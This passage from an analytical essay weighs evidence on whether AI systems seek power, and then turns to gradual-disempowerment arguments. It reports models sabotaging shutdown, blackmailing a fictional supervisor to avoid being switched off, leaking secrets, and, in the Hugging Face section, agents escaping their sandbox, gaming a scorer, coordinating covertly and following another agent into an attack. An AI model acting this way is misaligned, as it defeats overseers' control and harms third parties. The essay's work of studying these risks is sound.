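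Here $R_{\pi}$ is how well the model does, $R_{\pi_0}$ is how well random choices would do, and $R_{\pi^*_c}$ is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model actually averages 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it measures them as well as it can.

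Everitt and colleagues estimated the best a model could do by testing each ability separately and simulating what the model would achieve by combining them. The tower task requires measuring blocks, with a random error of about 10% in each measurement, so a careful model will measure every block several times. In another task, the model divides blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while the environment sometimes changes its actions or shows it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of these. They tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with three, four or five blocks.

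Most models fell short of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash did better but still didn't reach its estimated best.

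A relentless maximizer would have kept measuring as long as another measurement might help, so these models did not pursue the goal in the prompt relentlessly. But they may have had a second goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model that pursues goals weakly from one that also has the goal of finishing quickly.

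The models ranked much the same on all four tasks, and the ranking roughly matched how willing they were to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests a fairly stable trait, which developers could strengthen or weaken. The scores are out of date, however, and the study left out models trained to reason at length, the kind from which today's agents were developed. It excluded them because they often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

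### Consistent errors and random ones

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. If its mistakes are random, they won't add up to a takeover. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each there is. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

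Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. A coffee robot that misses the desk shows how this works:

| Where the robot leaves the cup | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m to the left | 9 | 0 | 0% |
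| 1 m or 5 m to the left, equally often | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 3 m to the left or 3 m to the right, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |

The first robot behaves as though it wanted the cup somewhere else. The last one just has bad aim.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because those questions are also harder, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate.

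Model size had a mixed effect on consistency. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the result for the hardest questions was very noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

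Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. This counts against the view that coherence comes automatically with capability. However, error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 10 to 1 and variance from 10 to 4, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

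Random errors can also be reduced. Averaging several answers to the same question cut the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues think this is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone, but an agent writing software can usually undo a mistake and try again.

The choice of tasks limits the conclusion more seriously. These tasks have correct answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives matched them fairly well. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if an objective were badly specified. Cotra's argument, and much of Ngo and colleagues' argument, is about badly specified objectives. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that models will become coherent in pursuing a goal nobody rewarded, but much less reason to doubt that they will consistently exploit a flawed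 reward.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

The condition that lost the most support in theory has had a partial revival in experiments. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, in both orders, and then looked for a utility function that would predict the answers. Their model allows for inconsistency by giving each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

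$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If $x$ averages 2, $y$ averages 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, a model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

Such a function fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one the money pump exploits, compared with the 25% expected if answers were chosen by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility.

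Mazeika and colleagues found that models of all sizes had a moderate preference for outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but larger models were strongly opposed to coercive power. Larger models were also more averse to a future in which their preferences had reversed, as Bostrom would have predicted. Mazeika and colleagues add that this aversion doesn't mean present models actively resist such changes.

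I don't think these results rescue the coherence argument. The format rules out one way of violating the axioms, since a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't answer that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness across different framings as a sign of completeness, but a model can answer a forced question decisively and still have the kind of gap Thornley described. To test for gaps, researchers would need to add a small bonus to one option and check whether the choice shifts.

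The bigger question is whether these preferences guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but this measured their answers rather than their actions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility-fitting procedure on seven newer models and again found coherent preferences, with fitted utilities that predicted 94% of new choices on average. It then used the resulting rankings in behavioural experiments and reported a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

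Other critics question how far the answers generalize. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that the preferences persist through rewording and translation into seven languages, but argues that deployment context changes them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that questions with only two possible answers introduce artefacts, though it grants that researchers must make a model trade one value against another to learn its priorities.

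*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) takes a more promising approach by having models choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. So a model may well have fairly consistent priorities within a task, but the utility function that fits its questionnaire answers may not be the one that guides its actions.

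### Resisting shutdown

The most direct test of the classical argument is to tell a working agent that it is about to be switched off. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could continue, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown.

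In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment to find out why. The team counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem, so looking around first counted as a failure. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
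| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning helped explain the earlier failures to comply. It typically wrote that it had to finish the maths or save its progress. In a third of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The team concluded that the models had received conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. It called this a real risk of accidents but not good evidence of a drive to survive.

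While the DeepMind team was still writing, Palisade published a follow-up which found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. The team tried Palisade's wording in its own setup and confirmed that it worked less well than the team's wording. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Palisade eventually tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

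Newspapers wrote about a possible "survival drive", but Palisade said it had no robust explanation, as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Thorstad is cautious because nothing harmful would have followed if the models had kept working, this was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model. He thinks the results for the other twelve might even count against widespread resistance. That depends on whether one expects users always to say that shutdown comes first. If they do, only Grok 4 looks worrying, but if they sometimes forget, o3 and GPT-5 do too.

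In the last row of the DeepMind table, which seems to me the most informative, Gemini let itself be switched off every time once it had submitted its answers. A system that valued survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist then as before, whereas Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to resist after delivering the cup. The result therefore counts against a survival drive but fits the classical account of survival as a subgoal.

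A commenter on the DeepMind post made a similar objection, arguing that the models did see that avoiding shutdown would help them but gave priority to explicit instructions, and that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task from a model that training has made generally inclined to preserve itself. The experiment gives evidence only of the first kind. The commenter rejected the distinction, since an agent that reasons this way in one task can do so in any task.

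Both sides can accept that the models act like the modified coffee robot that loses points for disabling its switch. Clear instructions make the penalty large enough to prevent resistance, but it is still unclear whether that holds when the model gives the task more weight. A one-week replication on the blog of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, ended with this question and suggested raising the stakes to see whether resistance returns despite the clearer instructions.

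### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Palisade's experiment, a model could avoid shutdown without hurting anybody. Anthropic tested whether models would also harm people. In the best-known version, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

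Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, letting the models send emails and read sensitive information on their own. Some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called this "agentic misalignment" and said it hadn't seen it in actual use of Claude.

A model that behaves this way has to connect its planned shutdown with information about somebody else and work out that a threat would change what that person does. This looks like a modest form of strategic awareness, used in planning. The model also defied explicit instructions, which makes the result harder to explain by ambiguity than Palisade's. But the researchers put the threat of shutdown, the secret and the deadline into the emails, so the model didn't have to look for a way to gain power. The experiment also doesn't show whether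 the model took the situation to be real.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticized this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too heavily on striking anecdotes, read human traits into the animals' behaviour and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. In the blackmail case, a transcript of one threat shows that a model can make one. Concluding that the model wants to keep running would require comparisons, such as a version in which the supervisor has a secret but plans no shutdown, and a prediction made in advance about how the results should differ.

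DeepMind's control experiment is a good example of what the critics ask for, since it changed one feature and made a simple explanation much more plausible. The criticism is a weaker objection to the basic claim that models sometimes act against instructions in pursuit of something. By the summer of 2026, the evidence for that claim no longer depended on scenarios involving fictional companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

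In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with the ExploitGym evaluation. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Instead they gained internet access, broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to one internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

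OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Greenblatt writes in his summary that the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working together on getting the scoring program to accept the cheats. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

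Early reports suggested that the agents were looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) wrote that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted OpenAI's statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and without malice. METR, however, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. On either account, their aim came from the test they were taking.

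That aim still wasn't the one OpenAI intended. The company describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company also concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and that the behaviour had first appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. An agent that spends days deceiving a scoring program is exploiting its supervisors' mistakes much as Cotra expected. It might do so because it wants a high score or because it takes getting a high score to be the task, and its behaviour during the test would be the same either way.

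The aim spread in a new way. Levine points out that hundreds of agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another AI agent, and that no human had given it to them. Language-model agents get their tasks from text, so a message from another agent can redirect them as a user's message would. This makes Heylighen's remark that language models take their goals from users' prompts less reassuring. The incident also shows how copies can come to cooperate without sharing any lasting goal. The agents were all taking the same test, so a cheat that one found would work for the rest.

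About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack, and at least one refused after working out that another agent was probably behind the malicious activity. Agents built from similar models can evidently respond differently to the same invitation, although some of the 500 may not have seen it.

The agents in this incident kept working on the same problem for days, whereas the early 2025 models in the earlier experiments made too little effort to measure a block twice. Hundreds of the agents also made the same mistake, in a setting where the scoring program could be fooled, while Hägele and colleagues would predict random errors. But this is a single incident, and people investigated it because it was so dramatic, so we can't use it to estimate what share of failures on long tasks are consistent.

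The published explanations attribute the attack to the evaluation, not to any long-term plan for what the agents would do after it ended. This is only moderately reassuring, because the investigators had little time and OpenAI limited them to events between July 7 and July 13. A week of records might not reveal a goal that was months away. The investigators also had to infer the agents' aims partly from written records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake.

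METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an unofficial summary of METR's May 2026 risk assessment, states that at least 16% of agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating, but that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking by models in use.

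### Which conditions current systems meet

The table gives my reading of this evidence for each condition. "Met" means at least some systems from 2025 and 2026 meet the condition in some settings.

| Condition | Status | What would settle it or extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with strategic awareness (Carlsmith) | Met for work on computers | Whether agents consider gaining power when nothing in the task suggests it |
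| Wanting defined by behaviour (Soares) | Met for assigned tasks | Whether agents work around operators who have clearly told them to stop |
| Exploiting supervisors' mistakes (Cotra) | Met | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Coherence over long tasks (Ngo) | Disputed | Repeating the Hot Mess measurements where the reward is flawed |
| Choices that maximize a utility function | Disputed | Whether one function predicts both what a model says and what it does |
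| Internally represented goals (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) | Behaviour alone can't settle it | Finding such goals inside the network and changing them |
| Lasting goals that make taking control worthwhile | No good evidence | No test yet separates a patient agent from an obedient one |

Most of the entries marked "met" concern what agents do within a task, but the entries that matter most for disempowerment concern what they would do beyond it, which existing experiments barely test. By resisting shutdown, Palisade's models could only complete a few more maths problems, and Anthropic's model could only get its own shutdown cancelled. Neither experiment offered an opportunity to take lasting control, so the models never faced the choice in Carlsmith's incentive condition.

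Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues, much as Cotra did, that success in tests becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems improve. But a test's inability to rule out a hidden goal is not evidence that there is one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began cheating within hours, in an environment their developers could inspect, and left a written record of much of what they did. An agent with plans for the distant future would have had good reason to avoid attracting that much attention, unless it was bad at planning or didn't expect anyone to look.

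## Arguments that need no goal-directed AI

AI systems could also end up with power that they never sought. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo lists three ways they might come to have too much power over humans. They might seek power as a means to other goals, value it for its own sake, or get it without aiming at it, for example because people give it to them. Most of the debate has been about the first of these. If people could lose control by giving it away, an argument for AI risk could drop its premise about agency, but it would then need premises about how companies, governments and economies behave.

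### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such a handover in the first half of his essay *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning mostly works by trying many things and doing more of what scores well, so it works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can use it to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the campaign can see which messages work. It is much harder to use it to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants, because nobody can score the attempts.

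Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, residents report 800 of them, and the city rewards an automated policing system for reducing the number of reports. Preventing 100 burglaries would reduce reports by 80. Introducing a longer form that deters a quarter of those 800 victims from reporting would reduce them by 200. A system that tries both will keep the longer form, even if it has no concept of burglary.

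People can correct such measures when they notice the problem, but Christiano expected society to become too complicated for people to do this without more machine learning, which would have the same weakness. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a page summarizing the essay and its discussion, describes a result in which official figures for growth, crime and happiness all look excellent while people's lives are miserable and hardly anyone can find out why. Giving up the technology would mean living a more extreme version of Amish life, which few people would consider.

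Christiano describes how people could lose control of society without any AI seeking power, but he relies on power-seeking to explain why they couldn't regain it. The second half of the essay is about systems that seek influence, and he later wrote that he regards catastrophic versions of the first half as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem would become permanent. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by then mostly AI systems, wouldn't want them to.

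### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain the permanence without power-seeking too. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't function without human labour and thought.
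3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one stops serving people, the others can get worse too.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

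The argument depends most on the idea that institutions serve people because they need people. In one of the paper's examples, customers can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas do the work, and the customers have money mainly because they work too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, by default most of that income would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want.

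Governments likewise need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and so can more easily ignore them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not. Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that ruined its followers would tend to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going.

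The comparison with oil states only partly supports the argument. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, so a government that relies less on its citizens' taxes doesn't always stop serving them. Good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that Norway still needs Norwegians to run it, and that no known state has been able to do without people entirely.

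Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would let this happen because companies and countries that keep humans in charge will fall behind those that don't. The change could also be pleasant for a long time. If human incomes doubled while the whole economy grew twentyfold, people would be richer, but their share of the economy's income would fall from all of it to a tenth. The paper calls this relative disempowerment, and contrasts it with absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Rising wages wouldn't be a reliable sign of safety, because in the paper's simplified model wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete.

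Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed the new wealth and shared it out, people would come to depend on the state at a time when it no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI-made media would also have the power to decide what they see. Each remedy relies more heavily on an institution that faces the same pressures. This is a good reason not to rely on any single institution, but it doesn't show that several reforms made together would fail.

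### Slow damage and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event would cause it, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some event caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover.

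She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash the markets, riots follow, and countries that no longer trust one another go to war. A healthier society might have survived the same attack. Suppose a society can normally absorb a shock of size 10, and each earlier disruption reduces that capacity by 1. After six disruptions it can absorb only a shock of size 4, so a shock of size 5 is enough to bring it down.

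Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't need an AI system that seeks power, but it does involve many agents, including whoever orchestrates the cyberattack and the criminals and governments that misuse AI for their own purposes. Kasirzadeh drops the assumption that a single AI system causes the catastrophe, so the scenario doesn't require such a system to have dangerous goals.

Her scenario ends in ruins, whereas the institutions in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could keep running smoothly without serving anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both as gradual loss of control, which it describes as unintentional and involving many agents. The table compares both scenarios with a takeover.

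| | Takeover by a power-seeking AI | Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually sudden, perhaps after long preparation | Slow weakening, then sudden collapse | Slow, possibly with no decisive moment |
| Why people can't recover | The AI holds the power and keeps it | The systems needed for recovery fail together | People no longer have the money, votes or skills to change course |
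| Who opposes correction | The AI | Possibly nobody | People and institutions that gain from the change |
| What AI must be like | It has goals that make taking control worthwhile | It can do or enable serious damage in many areas | It can replace people in almost all their roles |

The conclusions also make only modest claims about probability. Kasirzadeh defends a possible route to catastrophe without estimating how likely it is, and Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial. They quote AI researcher Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, but the six steps don't yield a number.

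### Whether repair needs an opponent

Carlsmith set harms like these aside because no AI system would resist people's attempts to correct them. If he is right, slow harms could be very bad but would seldom be permanent.

The reply is that incentives can keep people from repairing damage that nobody wants. Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to let AI run their economy and government. Each time a country does so, it gains 5 points, but all ten countries, including that one, lose 1 point of human influence over the world.

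- If none of them do it, each scores 0.
- If all ten do it, each scores 5 − 10 = −5.
- If nine do it and one holds out, the one that holds out scores −9.

All ten countries would be better off if they all stopped, but any country that stopped alone would go from −5 to −9. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, in practice, a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that don't. They add that the incentive to get around a rule grows with its cost.

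Dependence on AI systems can prevent people from repairing them, even if everyone agrees on the repair. If AI systems ran a country's food distribution and no one remembered how to do it without them, switching them off could cause a famine. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangers involve a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. People in such a world might not know what to repair.

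Carlsmith's point still holds in a weaker form. The ten countries could solve their problem with an enforceable treaty, whereas a power-seeking AI would look for a way around one. But some people would look for a way around the treaty too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public opinion. Companies that profit from automation could do the same with much better tools, so people can oppose a solution even when no AI does.

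Kasirzadeh considers the related objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered within a few years.

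In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it does, and that they organize, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. The objection is a little unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why resistance might fail and what could help it succeed. But neither paper gives a strong reason to think opposition would always fail.

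People who object have the most leverage while the economy still needs their labor, because they can strike. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the simplified model, many people will have little reason to strike until strikes no longer work. Jedlička doesn't conclude that opposition would make the future safe, and he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

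### The same argument or a different one

There is a good case that these arguments restate the original. In both, the danger is that something powerful will pursue a target that differs from what people want. In the original that thing is a machine, while here it is a market or a government, with machines doing the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Russell for the step about AI pursuing harmful rewards. A company that gets around regulators, strikes and shortages to make a profit wants profit in Soares's behavioural sense, so one could say that the agency premise now applies to the institution instead of the AI system.

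But the evidence and the remedies are different. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends less on facts about neural networks than on why states extended the vote, how wages respond to automation and whether countries can keep agreements. Their problem could also remain after researchers had solved the one that worried Bostrom and Russell. Even if every company's AI did exactly what the company asked, each might lobby for lower taxes and fewer human employees, and people as a whole would still lose influence. Conversely, a government could protect every worker's income and still lose control to a single misaligned system. Since either problem can arise without the other, it seems more accurate to call this a different argument for a similar conclusion.

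Someone who rejects the coherence argument and doubts that AI systems will seek power still has not answered Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The services Drexler imagined could put people out of work without having any lasting goals. The Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues designed to lack one of their three pillars of agency, could do the same, at least in research.

Kulveit and colleagues write that the process they describe need not involve "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs". Yet the AI in their scenario replaces managers, officials and soldiers, and it is hard to see how it could do that without planning over long periods and understanding how power works. Such systems would probably meet Carlsmith's conditions for planning and strategic awareness. The argument drops only the premise that they will seek power, so the rest of the debate about agency matters as much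 as before.

Handing over control would also give any system inclined to seek power more reason to do so. An agent with limited wants might attempt a takeover only if it was almost certain to succeed. It might never reach that position on its own, but it could if people had already put it in charge of the army and the power grid.

The goals of AI systems also affect whether people could recover. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that a world between control and disempowerment wouldn't last. If AI systems did roughly what people wanted, people would use them to build better ones and undo most of the damage. If people had lost the power to do that, the commenter thought they would go on to lose nearly everything. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about helpful AI, because each system would serve an owner whose interests conflict with other people's. They suggest, however, that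 AI delegates could represent people who can't keep up by themselves. That would work only if the delegates cared about those people, or at least reliably served them.
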